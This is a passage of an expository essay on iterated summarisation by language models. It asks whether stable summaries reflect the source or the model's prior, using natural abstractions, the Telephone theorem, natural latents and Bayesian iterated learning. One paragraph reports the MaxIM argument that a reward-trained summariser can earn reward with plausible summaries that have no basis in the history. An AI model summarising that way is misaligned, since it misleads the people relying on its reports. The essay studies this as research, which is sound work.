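# Iterated summarisation: telling structure in the source from the summariser's prior

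## Iterated summarisation and the question its stable summaries raise

Iterated summarisation means summarising a text, then summarising the summary, and so on. The summariser may be one person, a chain of people, or a large language model, which is a program trained on a large amount of text to produce more text. Details drop out, and after some rounds the text often stops changing. What remains can be little more than a moral.

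Iterated summarisation also happens outside experiments. A software agent that works for hours cannot keep its whole history in context, so it keeps a running summary and rewrites it as new events occur. *MaxIM* (2026) is about training models to do this. When further rounds no longer change a summary, it may have captured what is essential in the source, or it may be what this summariser would write about nearly any source.

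### The operator and its chain

In an invented source text, blight kills the potato crop on an island. Most families had bought new seed from the mainland, but Marta, a widow, had kept planting her grandmother's variety, and the neighbours had laughed at her for it. Only her field survives. She gives the seed away, household by household, and the next autumn the island has potatoes again.

The *summarisation operator* is the model, the prompt and the decoding settings together, treated as one rule that turns a text into one of equal or shorter length. The prompt is the written instruction, such as "Summarise this in one sentence". The decoding settings govern how the model picks each next word. The best known, temperature, sets how much chance enters the choice. Changing the model, the prompt or the decoding settings makes a new operator. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) define their operator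 in the same way in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, though their task was revision, with GPT-5.5 polishing scientific abstracts for ten rounds under one fixed prompt.

Write S for the operator and x₀ for the source text. The *chain* is the sequence x₁ = S(x₀), x₂ = S(x₁), and so on. For the island story it might run:

- x₁: After blight destroyed the island's potatoes, a widow gave away the old seed her neighbours had mocked, and the island replanted.
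- x₂: An island recovered from a failed harvest because a widow shared her seed.
- x₃: An island community recovered from a failed harvest by sharing.
- x₄: A community overcomes hardship by working together.
- x₅: A community overcomes hardship by working together.

The mockery disappears at x₂, the widow at x₃ and the harvest at x₄. Since S(x₄) = x₄, the fourth text is a *fixed point*, a text the operator returns unchanged.

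Requiring an exact match is strict, because a model may keep moving commas indefinitely. An *approximate fixed point* is a text that changes by less than a stated threshold when summarised again. Wu and colleagues measure this change by normalised edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one version into the next, divided by the length of the longer version. They count a text as settled when, for two consecutive steps, this distance stays below 0.02 and the word count changes by less than 3%.

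A threshold that suits whole abstracts works badly for one-sentence summaries. If the operator changed "A community" in x₄ to "The community", the substance would stay the same, but three character edits in a 53-character sentence give a distance of 0.057, nearly three times the limit. Adding the word "not" to a 1,200-character abstract can reverse a claim, yet the distance is only about 0.003, so the two versions count as the same text.

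If S is deterministic and never lengthens a text, the chain must eventually return to a text it has already produced, because only finitely many texts are no longer than the source. From then on it repeats forever. That a chain settles is therefore weak evidence of anything, and the more interesting questions are how fast it settles and where it ends.

Repeated rewriting can settle into a cycle of several texts instead of a single stable one. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (2026), a study of language models that repeatedly repair program code, calls a loop of length one a "fixed point" and a longer loop a "cycle". *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from repeated paraphrasing, where a sentence about the US Senate filibuster comes to alternate between two wordings, "serves as a safeguard" and "acts as a protection".

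A text can also stop changing for trivial reasons. In the code-repair study, a fixed point may mean that the model reports no bugs, or that its edit failed because it tried to replace a passage that does not occur in the code. Similarly, an operator whose prompt asks for a one-sentence summary has little left to do once its input is one sentence, so the summary may be stable because of the length instruction, regardless of its subject.

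If decoding involves chance, a chain may never settle on one text. It can still have a *stationary distribution*, which is a probability distribution over texts that another step leaves unchanged. For example, the chain might produce x₄ with probability 0.7 and "Neighbours overcome hardship together" with probability 0.3. Setting the temperature to zero does not always remove the chance. In the zero-temperature runs of Wu and colleagues, all 50 abstracts reached a step with no change, but only 46 (92%) were unchanged in the last round. The other four must have left a fixed point, which is impossible under a deterministic rule. Treating the summariser as "one rule" is therefore an idealisation, though a useful one.

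### Basins and the prior

The *basin* of a fixed point is the set of source texts whose chains end there. If a story about farmers rebuilding a bridge also ends at x₄, it lies in the same basin as the story about Marta's potatoes. The two stories may well end there because they have something in common. But if a bread recipe and a report on a bank merger end there too, the basin is evidence about the operator.

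The *prior* is what the summariser tends to say before reading the source text, or regardless of it. One way to reveal it is to supply almost no source. Suppose a model is given only the line "There was once a village" and, when asked what the story is about, answers "A village learns the value of community". The model took the village from the input but supplied the lesson about community from its prior.

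*MaxIM* argues formally that a summariser's prior can override the source when training rewards a summary only for helping to predict some later outcome. Many different histories lead to the same outcome, so the reward does not determine what the summary should contain. The model can then earn the reward with plausible text that fits the outcome but has no basis in the history. In the extreme case, the model writes the same summary for every source, and a reader learns nothing from it about which source was summarised.

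Not every departure from the source comes from the prior, though. *When Less is More* (2026), on how language models compress texts, distinguishes two kinds of error. In "knowledge overwriting", the model replaces source content with conflicting knowledge of its own. In "semantic drift", the text stays fluent and on topic, but the model damages relations within it, for example by swapping roles or detaching a qualifier from what it qualifies. If the neighbours end up giving seed to Marta, that could be drift, with no expectation behind it. A prior would pull summaries in the same direction from many starting points.

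### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The optimistic reading of a stable summary draws on an idea from AI alignment research, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that many different minds come to use roughly the same high-level concepts because the world favours those concepts. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, set it out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) as three claims:

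- *Abstractability*: for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself.
- *Human-compatibility*: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- *Convergence*: a wide variety of minds and machines learn and use approximately the same summaries.

His standard illustration is a box of gas. Collisions scramble the particles' positions and speeds until nobody could recover them, but leave the total energy, the number of particles and the volume unchanged. Predicting the gas a little later requires those few numbers, and hardly anything else helps. In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan give the example of a mouse running from a cat. The mouse has to track where the cat is and which way it is heading, but gains nothing by tracking the cat's individual hairs,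 whose effects become negligible before they reach it. Other animals with different aims would need the same facts about the cat, which is why we might expect their concepts to agree.

Wentworth's interest in this is practical. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview, he argues that if the hypothesis holds, researchers should be able to look inside a neural network and find concepts they recognise. He also argues that babies must largely pick out candidate concepts before they hear the words for them, because a baby learns "apple" from one or two examples even though there are astronomically many ways to sort images into apples and non-apples.

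It is still unclear how far the hypothesis is true. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start from a problem that the philosopher W. V. Quine made famous, which is that two models can make identical predictions and still differ completely in their internal structure. As evidence on the other side, they cite the fact that language works at all and the success of engineers in merging parts of separately trained networks. Jenner and colleagues call the evidence from neural networks mixed, and cite work in which networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data in the same order, still learned different representations. A related conjecture, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, is that networks trained on different data converge to one statistical model of reality. According to *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026), models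 trained for similar tasks do sometimes converge, but it is unclear how far the conjecture holds.

A stable summary looks like a test of all this. Wentworth hoped for an "abstraction thermometer", an instrument that someone could point at any environment to read off its abstractions, and iterated summarisation seems to be a simple one. Each round destroys detail, much as collisions do in the gas, and whatever survives every round looks like the part that matters. Wentworth's Telephone theorem (only perfectly conserved information stays relevant over long distances) lends this analogy some mathematical support. If several models arrived at the same sentence, that would look like convergence.

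The analogy depends on the word "summary", however, which has two senses here. In the hypothesis, a summary is a quantity that supports predictions, like the energy of the gas. A story summary such as "A community overcomes hardship by working together" would not help anyone predict whether Marta's island will have potatoes next year. The laws of physics determine which details of the gas disappear, whereas in a chain of summaries that depends on a trained model and the instructions somebody wrote for it. Wentworth planned to test the hypothesis with simulated physical systems and by training models in environments with known abstractions, not by summarising stories.

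### Three stories with one ending

Two more invented stories can be compared with the island story. In the first, a flood washes away the only bridge in a valley, and farmers from both banks rebuild it before winter. In the second, the last bakery in a mining town is about to close. Forty families buy shares in it and quarrel for a year over who is in charge, and the bakery stays open. Suppose the same operator takes all three stories to x₄: "A community overcomes hardship by working together."

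One explanation is that the stories share this structure. Each has a community, a hardship and some joint effort, which remain after the chain removes details such as potatoes, timber and bread. The sentence fits the bridge story very well but the bakery story less well, because the quarrel takes up most of it. For the island story, the sentence leaves out that one stubborn woman was right when everyone else was wrong.

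Another explanation is that the model is biased towards this moral and would produce it for almost any story set in a village. Work on repeated transmission between learners makes this a serious possibility, because under some conditions such chains converge to the learner's prior regardless of where they start. The prompt could also be the cause, since an instruction to "give the theme of this story" calls for a general statement about life, and the number of such statements is limited.

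We cannot tell from the three endings which of these explanations holds. Let F(s, m, p) be the final text for source s, model m and prompt p. The experiment varied only s and found the same F for all three stories. We would see this result if F depended on some feature the stories share, but also if F did not depend on s at all. The explanations may also hold together, since the stories may share a structure that the model favours and the prompt requests, in which case all three would contribute to the result.

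### What "world structure" can mean

A stable summary reveals *world structure* if it reflects regularities that exist independently of the summariser. These regularities can exist in three places, and evidence about one place may be of little use for the others.

They can be in *this source*. Marta's neighbours did replant with her seed, and a reader can check that against the text. They can be in the *training corpus*, the writing the model learned from. Perhaps most stories about villages in trouble do end in cooperation, in which case a model that predicts cooperation has learned something true about stories. Or they can be in the *world* that the texts describe. Whether communities in trouble usually pull together is a question for historians and social scientists. This last sense is close to the philosophical debate over natural kinds, which is about whether some categories follow real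 divisions in nature or all are human conventions. Jenner and colleagues connect that debate with the hypothesis.

The three can differ. People may write more often about villages that saved themselves than about villages that emptied out, so a model could represent the corpus accurately but villages inaccurately. It could also be right about villages in general but wrong about the one in the source. The natural abstraction hypothesis is about the world, but comparing a summary with its source tests only the summary's accuracy about that source.

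The *prior* also needs separating from the *prompt*, because both are in place before the source arrives and both can lead different stories to similar final summaries. Whoever wrote the prompt can easily change it, but the prior is part of the model and stays the same when they do. The prompt "Say who did what, in one sentence" might well have kept Marta in the story. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues found that distortion builds up when language models translate a text repeatedly, and that careful prompting reduces it, which is a reason to count the prompt as a separate cause.

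Published work does not always separate the effect of the prompt from the model's prior. Wu and colleagues describe their revised abstracts as settling into a "model-preferred" region, but every run used the same prompt, which told GPT-5.5 to act as an expert scientific editor and to improve clarity and conciseness. We therefore cannot tell whether the model prefers that region or whether any competent editor would reach it given those instructions. The two effects are not completely separate in any case, because even a bare "Summarise this" leaves the model to decide what a summary is for, and that decision depends on its prior.

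### What the controls vary

To pull the explanations apart, an experimenter has to change one thing and keep the rest still.

| Control | What stays fixed | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring source dependence (how much the final summary tells about which source began the chain) | Model, prompt, decoding settings | The source text, across many sources |
| Changing the model | Source text, prompt and, as far as possible, decoding settings | The model, and with it the prior |
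| Changing the prompt | Source text, model, decoding settings | The instruction |
| Counter-prior sources (texts whose content contradicts what the summariser expects) | The whole operator and, as far as possible, the setting, length and style of the text | Whether events go the expected way |
| Planted latent variable (a hidden factor that experimenters build into a set of texts) | The whole operator and the recipe for the surface of the texts | The value of the hidden factor |

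A counter-prior version of the island story would keep the blight, the widow and the laughing neighbours but change the ending, so that Marta locks her barn and half the houses are empty by spring. If the chain of summaries from that version also ended with a community overcoming hardship, the story's structure could not explain the result.

Changing the model varies less than it seems to, because two models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text. Their agreement could reflect that shared text as easily as the source or the world. When experimenters plant a variable in the source, they know the right answer, which is usually unknown. Because they put it there themselves, the test bears on world structure only in the first sense, structure in the source.

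## Why information that survives repeated compression might be an abstraction

In the party game Telephone, players whisper a message from one to the next until the last player says it aloud. A chain of summaries has the same form. Wentworth thinks much of the physical world does too, since influences reach distant places by passing through everything in between. The best argument for reading stable summaries as abstractions starts from his Telephone theorem, which concerns what information can still arrive after many steps.

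### Mutual information

Suppose an experimenter writes eight versions of the island story by varying three details independently: the hero is a widow or a widower, the crop is potatoes or barley, and the village recovers or empties out. She picks a version at random. A reader who wants to identify it needs the answers to three yes/no questions, so the reader's uncertainty, or *entropy*, is three bits. The summary "A village lost its harvest and recovered" answers one of the questions and leaves two bits of uncertainty. The *mutual information* between source and summary is the reduction, here one bit:

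I(X₀; Xₜ) = H(X₀) − H(X₀ | Xₜ)

X₀ is the randomly chosen source and Xₜ is the text after t rounds. H(X₀) is the entropy of the source before anyone reads the summary, and H(X₀ | Xₜ) is the average entropy that remains after reading it. If all eight versions of the source lead to the same summary, the mutual information is zero.

Mutual information depends on the set of possible sources. If only one source is possible, there is no uncertainty to reduce, so the mutual information is zero however faithful the summary is.

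### The Telephone theorem

In each round the summariser sees only the latest text. This makes the sequence of texts a *Markov chain*, which means that, given the current text, the next one does not depend on any earlier text. An agent that keeps the original document open while it revises its summary breaks this condition, so the theorem does not apply to it.

The proof begins with a reader who has both Xₜ and Xₜ₊₁. The newer text came from the older one alone, so it adds nothing about the source, and I(X₀; Xₜ, Xₜ₊₁) equals I(X₀; Xₜ). Splitting the same quantity the other way round gives

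I(X₀; Xₜ) = I(X₀; Xₜ₊₁) + I(X₀; Xₜ | Xₜ₊₁)

The last term is the information about the source that the older text would add for someone who already has the newer one. It cannot be negative, so mutual information with the source never rises from one round to the next. Since mutual information also cannot fall below zero, it must level off.

Once it has levelled off, the last term is close to zero. Someone with the older text would then assign nearly the same probability to each possible source as someone with the newer one. The list of these probabilities given Xₜ, fₜ(Xₜ) = P(X₀ | Xₜ), contains all the information Xₜ has about the source. By the theorem, fₜ(Xₜ) and fₜ₊₁(Xₜ₊₁) agree ever more closely as t grows. Information that survives many steps is therefore carried by quantities that stay nearly constant from one step to the next, as the total energy does in a box of gas.

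The theorem gives no speed, but large losses can happen only a limited number of times. A chain that starts with three bits can lose half a bit or more in at most six rounds, though those rounds could come at any time.

Information that is slightly corrupted in each round is almost entirely lost after many rounds. Wentworth's *Abstractions as Redundant Information* gives the example of a coin and a paper record of how it landed, each repeatedly reset to match the other. The original result lasts forever if the record is always right, but almost nothing remains of it after a hundred steps if the record is wrong 10% of the time. Likewise, if each round of summarising reverses a story's ending with probability 0.1, the first summary carries 0.53 bits about the original ending. The tenth has the right ending about 55% of the time and carries 0.008 bits.

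Wentworth found one important exception. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of a third, throws the third away, cuts two more to match each of those, and so on. No piece exactly matches its parent, but the average length in each generation settles down because the errors of more and more copies cancel out. Information can survive imperfect copying when the number of copies grows, but summaries have less room for spare copies as they get shorter.

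### Natural latents

Information can survive many rounds of summarising without being an abstraction. In the game of Telephone, the words usually get garbled but the message keeps its rough length. Similarly, a story in French may well stay in French through every round, even though the story isn't about the language.

Wentworth uses redundancy to decide which quantities count as abstractions. His example in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* is a spinning gear. Any small patch of the metal is enough to estimate the gear's rotation speed, which predicts how every other patch moves. But a distant patch carries no information about how a single atom jiggles.

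Wentworth and Lorell turn this into a definition. A *latent variable* is a quantity that nobody observes directly but that a model uses to explain what people do observe. A latent Λ is *natural* over the parts X₁, …, Xₙ of a system if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: given Λ, the parts are independent, so P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: each part alone is enough to work out Λ. In the approximate version, H(Λ | Xᵢ) is at most some small ε for every part.

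Suppose a die with an unknown bias is rolled 1,000 times, and the two parts are the first 500 rolls and the last 500. The first half helps to predict the second only by revealing the bias, so the bias mediates between them. Either half gives nearly the same estimate of the bias, so the bias is also redundant.

The parts must be large enough, however. In a less technical essay, Wentworth and Lorell show that three flips of a biased coin have no natural latent if each flip counts as a part. A natural latent would have to be readable from any single flip, so it could hold only about one bit and would amount to the result of the first flip, which the other two flips do not reveal.

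The central theorem in Wentworth and Lorell is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. If two parts share information only through the mediator, then anything that can be read off each part alone can also be read off the mediator. In their example, a coin's bias is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and someone flips the coin 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. Given the second batch, the average uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first is 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that, given the coin's bias, the average uncertainty about that majority side is at most about 0.12 bits.

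It follows that a natural latent is the smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable, and that two natural latents over the same parts carry the same information. This bears on whether different minds converge on the same concepts. Suppose Alice and Bob make identical predictions about two observable things while using different concepts, and each one's concepts account for all the correlation between the two. Alice's concept is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever his is, exactly when hers is a natural latent. If hers is a natural latent, the guarantee follows from the theorem about mediators. Conversely, Bob could use either observable itself as his concept, so the guarantee requires Alice's concept to be a function of each observable, which is the redundancy condition.

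### The case for stable summaries

Stories tend to repeat what matters in them. In a full-length version of the bridge story, the farmers' cooperation would show when they meet to agree on a plan, when they haul timber and when they share a meal at the end. A reader who lost any one of these scenes could still tell that the farmers cooperated. The river's name might appear only once, so a summariser that drops material more or less at random will probably lose the name early and the cooperation late, if at all.

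Repeated summarising would then keep redundant information and discard the rest. If what remains also explains why the parts of the story go together, it is a natural latent, and any reader whose own concepts explain those connections must be able to derive it. If several models then reached the same final sentence, the story would explain their agreement, even if the models had nothing else in common.

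Wentworth and Lorell give an example that looks even closer to a chain of summaries. In some Markov chains, the state splits into a component that almost certainly stays the same over T steps and one that gets thoroughly scrambled. The stable component is then an approximate natural latent between the initial state and the state at step T.

For summaries, though, a result of this kind is too easy to obtain. Let Λ be the final text of any deterministic operator. Anyone with the source can compute Λ by running the operator, and anyone with the final text already has it. Once Λ is known, the final text has no remaining correlation with the source. Both conditions hold exactly, but they would also hold for an operator that reduced every story to its first letter. To capture structure in the source, a summary has to be natural over the source's parts, such as its scenes or the fates of its characters,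 and the Telephone theorem does not involve those parts.

### What the theorem leaves open

The Telephone theorem limits how much information the final text can carry about which source began the chain. It does not imply that the content of the final text came from the source. Suppose an operator summarises every village story as "A community overcomes hardship by working together" and every city story as "Ambition has its price". If the two kinds are equally common, the final sentence carries one bit about the source, and further rounds preserve that bit perfectly. But the bit only distinguishes village stories from city stories, and neither moral has to be true of any of them. Someone who knew the operator could recover the bit equally well if the two sentences were swapped.

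A chain that always ends at the same sentence, whatever the source, satisfies the theorem trivially. Mutual information falls to zero and stays there, and fₜ becomes the list of probabilities a reader would have had before seeing any summary. The list then stays the same at every step, but it contains no information about the source. Jenner, Lang and Chan point out that the theorem also covers the opposite extreme, where a chain preserves all its information, for example because its operator copies its input.

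The theorem holds under both readings, so a chain that obeys it is not evidence for either. How much of the source survives has to be measured across many sources.

### The constant summary

The two conditions for a natural latent offer a better test, because a constant summary satisfies only one of them when the parts of the source are correlated. It satisfies redundancy with zero error, since each part "determines" a sentence that is always the same. Mediation requires the parts to be independent given the summary. Conditioning on a constant changes no probabilities, so correlated parts stay correlated, and the error is the mutual information between them, I(X₁; X₂) when there are two.

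Wentworth and Lorell describe the same boundary in the Ising model, which represents a magnet as a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down. When neighbours influence each other weakly, distant regions are nearly independent, and a latent with no content is natural. When the influence is strong, most of the tiny magnets align, so distant regions are correlated and the natural latent is the direction in which most of them point.

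Suppose half the stories in a collection are about cooperation and half are about people leaving, and each story is split into two halves. Each half contains one or more clues to the theme, and each clue is correct 90% of the time, independently of the others. The theme mediates perfectly between the halves, so its only error is in redundancy, which is the uncertainty about the theme that remains after reading one half. The constant sentence has only a mediation error, which is the correlation between the halves that it leaves unexplained.

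| Clues in each half | Redundancy error of the true theme | Mediation error of a constant sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 bits | 0.32 bits |
| 3 | 0.14 bits | 0.75 bits |

With one clue per half, the constant sentence has a smaller error than the true theme and so looks like the better latent, but with three clues per half the true theme's error is clearly smaller. The test therefore needs sources that express their theme several times. It also needs the probabilities of the clues. Nobody knows these for ordinary fiction, but an experimenter who plants a hidden factor in a set of texts can choose them.

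An experiment that checked only for redundancy would be misleading. One could cut a story in half, run a separate chain of summaries from each half, and check whether both chains end at the same sentence. A summariser that writes the same moral for every text would get a perfect score on this test.

### Criticisms of the theory

People who share Wentworth's hopes for his theory have criticised it in detail. Jenner, Lang and Chan wrote formal proofs of some of his results and listed what they thought was missing. Nate Soares, who had pursued a similar idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, questioned Wentworth at length about the mathematics and afterwards thought that the intuitions were good but the technical results were oversold.

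Much of the dispute is about the theorems' reliance on infinity. The Telephone theorem describes a limit after infinitely many steps, but Jenner and colleagues argue that useful abstractions belong to particular distances. A gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away but is irrelevant in another galaxy. Soares objected to a related theorem, the main result of *Abstractions as Redundant Information*. The paper defines redundant information as whatever survives indefinite resampling, which means discarding the value of one variable, drawing a new value using all the others, and repeating with another variable. Soares found that the theorem needs infinitely many variables and that the infinite case can differ from the limit of the finite ones. He had hoped to learn something about ordinary concepts such as "window", which apply to only finitely many objects.

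The essay gives an example of how delicate these limits are. Many noisy measurements of a stick preserve a good record of its length if there are far more measurements than rounds of resampling, but if there are far more rounds than measurements, the record drifts until it is lost.

Wentworth accepted most of this. He agreed that finite approximations were the right goal, and later said he had underestimated how hard they would be to reach. The 2025 paper by Wentworth and Lorell makes some progress, with theorems about natural latents that include error bounds for finite systems. Because the bounds get worse as the number of parts grows, Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping a thousand die rolls into two halves.

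The objection about distance applies to summaries. In the chain from the island story, the second text still has the widow and her seed, while the fixed point has neither. If the best abstraction of a story appears somewhere in the middle of the chain, running the chain to its fixed point will destroy it. Jenner and colleagues suggest looking for plateaus, stretches where the mutual information with the start holds steady before falling again. These can't be found by examining only the final text.

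*Abstractions as Redundant Information* calls it "basically proven" that the information relevant far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system, but admits that the argument does not yet address the size of that summary. Jenner and colleagues would not call this proven, because for them the size was the whole claim. Wentworth conceded that he had been overexcited. Iterated summarisation has a similar problem. The final text is usually short because of the prompt, in which case its shortness is not evidence that the source had a small core.

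The choice of parts is more contentious. Jenner and colleagues imagine two particles that are always either both to the left of a point or both to the right of it. The particles' positions share information, but the same system may have no redundancy when described by the particles' centre of mass and the distance between them. Physicists use both descriptions. Wentworth replied that physics is local, so dividing the world into neighbouring patches of space and time is strongly preferable to other divisions. His critics were not convinced, since the centre of mass also seems reasonable to use. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two agents can agree on a division. Physics doesn't determine how to divide a story, so a critic could divide the island story by sentence, by character or by season, and different summaries might be natural over each.

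Information theory also does not account for how hard a message is to decode. Jenner and colleagues give the example of a scrambling function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The scrambled message contains all the information in the original but is useless to anyone trying to recover that information. Wentworth agreed that this was a gap and said he was working on it. The village-and-city operator is a mild case of the same problem, because its final sentences carry one bit of information that a reader would never guess from the words.

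### Patterns that no single part contains

A reader of the essay by Wentworth and Lorell objected that "dog" is not redundant over atoms, because no single atom in a dog reveals that it belongs to one. The information is in how the atoms combine. The reply called this an active topic of research. Requiring every atom to reveal the dog is too strict, and requiring only that the dog stay recognisable after the loss of one atom is too lenient. A natural condition between the two is that most random samples of 2% of the atoms are enough to identify the dog. The simple version of this condition fails because a message could in principle be encoded so that any 2% of the pieces reveal all of it while any single piece reveals nothing.

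Many stories also make their point through a combination of separate parts. Marta's neighbours laugh at her in the first half of the island story, and hers is the only field to survive in the second. The point of the story is arguably that the person they mocked was right, which neither half contains on its own. A process that kept only redundant information would lose that point and keep the hardship, which appears throughout. A summary can therefore survive repeated compression for the reason the theory gives and still miss what a careful reader would take from the text.

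### Too many natural latents

Another reader asked which natural latents we should expect a mind to learn. A large collection of dogs has general properties that any big sample reveals. The same is true of three-legged dogs with grey fur, whose latent would be "dog, three legs, grey", and of countless other groups. With N dogs there are 2^N possible groups, and no system could learn a concept for each.

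The reply to a similar worry was that latents differ in how much of the world they cover. The features cats share are spread across all the world's cats, whereas one cat's genome is found only in that cat's cells. The wider latent is more likely to matter to any given agent, unless the agent expects to deal with that particular cat repeatedly. The critic answered with the example of a mouse, which needs to avoid the cat every time and may have little use for what cats across the world share.

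Soares had a related doubt, that this way of defining concepts is circular. If the concept "window" is whatever one could infer about a window from all other windows, one must already know which things are windows. Wentworth and Lorell answer that clustering algorithms are circular in the same way. These algorithms assign points to groups, recompute each group's properties, reassign the points, and usually settle on one of a fairly small number of solutions. On this view, the world limits which concepts are available, and each mind uses some of them.

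A story can also contain more than one possible abstraction. In the bakery story, the rescue and the quarrel both run through many scenes, and each could satisfy the two conditions for some division of the text. If a chain keeps the rescue and drops the quarrel, the rescue may be a real pattern, but the source alone does not explain why it survived and the quarrel did not.

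## Why repeated transmission can end at the learner's prior

The summariser's expectations might determine whether it keeps the rescue or the quarrel in the bakery story, since the source does not. Researchers who study the evolution of language have worked out the mathematics of this, because a language also passes along a chain. Children learn it from people who learned it the same way, a process the researchers call *iterated learning*.

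*Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) describes computer simulations, from the late 1990s onwards, of language passing along a chain of artificial speakers. Each speaker learned from a sample of its predecessor's utterances and then produced utterances for the next speaker to learn from. The chains began with random pairings of strings and meanings and ended with orderly languages in which the parts of a phrase match the parts of its meaning, as in "cyan pentagon". This raised the question of whether the order was in the learning algorithms from the start and the chain merely brought it out. The simulations could not fully settle this, because it was unclear exactly what each algorithm favoured.

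Griffiths and Kalish (2007) studied learners whose preferences are stated explicitly as a prior, in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*. They proved that, for one kind of learner, repeated transmission ends at that prior.

### The proof

Each learner sees some data d and settles on a hypothesis h about where the data came from. In the original setting the hypothesis is a language and the data are utterances. The learner starts with a prior probability P(h) for each hypothesis. It also knows the likelihood P(d | h), which is the probability that someone who holds h would produce d. Bayes' rule combines them into the *posterior*, the probability of the hypothesis after seeing the data:

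P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d)

Here P(d) is the overall probability of the data, the sum of P(d | h) P(h) over all hypotheses. The learner then *samples* from the posterior, so if one hypothesis has posterior probability 0.7, the learner adopts it 70% of the time. It produces new data from the hypothesis it adopted, and the next learner, which has the same prior, sees only those data.

Suppose that at some point in the chain the current learner holds each hypothesis with exactly its prior probability. The data it produces then have probability P(d), and the next learner adopts a hypothesis h′ with probability

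Σ P(h′ | d) P(d) = Σ P(d | h′) P(h′) = P(h′)

where both sums run over all possible data. The first step substitutes Bayes' rule, and P(d) cancels. The second uses the fact that the probabilities of all possible data under h′ add up to 1. The next learner therefore also holds each hypothesis with its prior probability, which makes the prior the stationary distribution.

This shows only that a chain at the prior stays there. To show that other chains reach it, Griffiths and Kalish use a standard theorem about Markov chains. If every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other, and the chain does not cycle at fixed intervals, it approaches the same stationary distribution from any start. Intuitively, the first data enter the chain once, while each learner applies the prior again. The procedure is also equivalent to Gibbs sampling, a method for drawing from a complicated distribution by redrawing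 one variable at a time. Known results about Gibbs sampling imply that the distance to the prior shrinks geometrically.

The distribution of texts also converges. After many steps, the probability of any particular text is the same as if a learner had picked a hypothesis from its prior and written from that, with no input. The mutual information between the first text and the last falls to zero.

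Griffiths and Kalish use "prior" broadly, to cover everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to reach, including limited memory and knowledge from other areas. They suggest thinking of it as the amount of evidence a learner needs before adopting a hypothesis. A language model's prior, in this sense, would include the prompt.

### A village that recovers or empties out

Suppose the village in a story either recovered (hypothesis A) or emptied out (hypothesis B). Every learner gives A a prior probability of 0.8. Each passes on a single word, "recovered" or "emptied", which matches the learner's belief 90% of the time.

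A learner who receives "recovered" gives A a posterior probability of 0.72/0.74, or 0.97. A learner who receives "emptied" gives it 0.08/0.26, or 0.31. If the previous learner believed A, the next one samples A with probability 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.31 = 0.91. If the previous learner believed B, the probability is 0.1 × 0.97 + 0.9 × 0.31 = 0.37. The chain therefore moves from B to A four times as readily as from A to B, and in the long run 80% of learners believe A.

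| Steps from the start | Probability of A, if the first learner believed A | Probability of A, if the first learner believed B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Each step multiplies the gap between the two columns by about 0.53. After ten steps the gap is 0.002, so the last learner's belief barely depends on the first learner's.

Passing on more data slows this down without changing where it ends. If each learner passes on five words instead of one, the factor rises to 0.96, and two-thirds of the initial gap remains after ten steps. An experimenter who stopped there would conclude that the chain preserves its source, though it eventually settles at 0.8 from either start. Griffiths and Kalish found the same pattern in simulations with 260 possible languages, where the number of utterances per learner changed the speed but not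 the final distribution. Likewise, a chain of long abstracts may keep traces of its source for many more rounds than a chain of single sentences, even if both eventually lose them.

The conclusion also requires some noise. If the word always matched the belief, a chain that started at B would stay at B. Griffiths and Kalish use the term *sink* for a state that a chain can enter but never leave. If there is more than one sink, where the chain ends can depend on where it starts.

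### Learners who pick the likelier hypothesis

Now suppose each learner adopts the hypothesis with the higher posterior probability instead of sampling. With words that are 90% reliable, a learner that receives "emptied" gives A a probability of only 0.31 and adopts B, while one that receives "recovered" adopts A. Every learner therefore believes the word it receives. Because that word is wrong 10% of the time in either direction, the chain settles at 0.5.

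If words are 70% reliable, A still has a posterior probability of 0.63 after the learner hears "emptied". A learner that always picks the more probable option therefore adopts A whatever it hears, and every chain is at A after one step. Chains of learners that sample from the posterior still settle at a 0.8 probability of A.

| How the learner chooses | Reliability of the word | Long-run probability of A | Factor by which the start's influence shrinks per step |
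|---|---|---|---|
| Samples from the posterior | 90% | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| Samples from the posterior | 70% | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| Picks the likelier hypothesis | 90% | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| Picks the likelier hypothesis | 70% | 1 | 0 |

All four chains have the same prior, so the end of a chain need not equal the prior. In the third row, any prior for A between 0.5 and 0.9 would give the same result.

The choice between sampling a hypothesis and picking the most likely one resembles a language model's temperature setting. At temperature 1, the model samples each next word from its own probabilities. At temperature 0, it takes the most probable word, which is called greedy decoding. The analogy is loose because the model chooses word by word, and a series of most probable words need not form the most probable text. Even so, a chain run at temperature 0 is poor evidence of how much probability a model assigns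 to something.

An intermediate temperature can move the long-run probability of a hypothesis towards certainty or away from it. In the village example, a temperature of 0.5 would square the posterior odds between the two hypotheses before the learner samples. The long-run probability of A then falls from 0.8 to 0.75 if the words are 90% reliable, but rises to 0.91 if they are 70% reliable. Lowering the temperature makes the learner more likely to choose the hypothesis with the higher posterior probability, which may be the one with the higher prior or the one the previous learner chose.

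### How a slight preference can dominate

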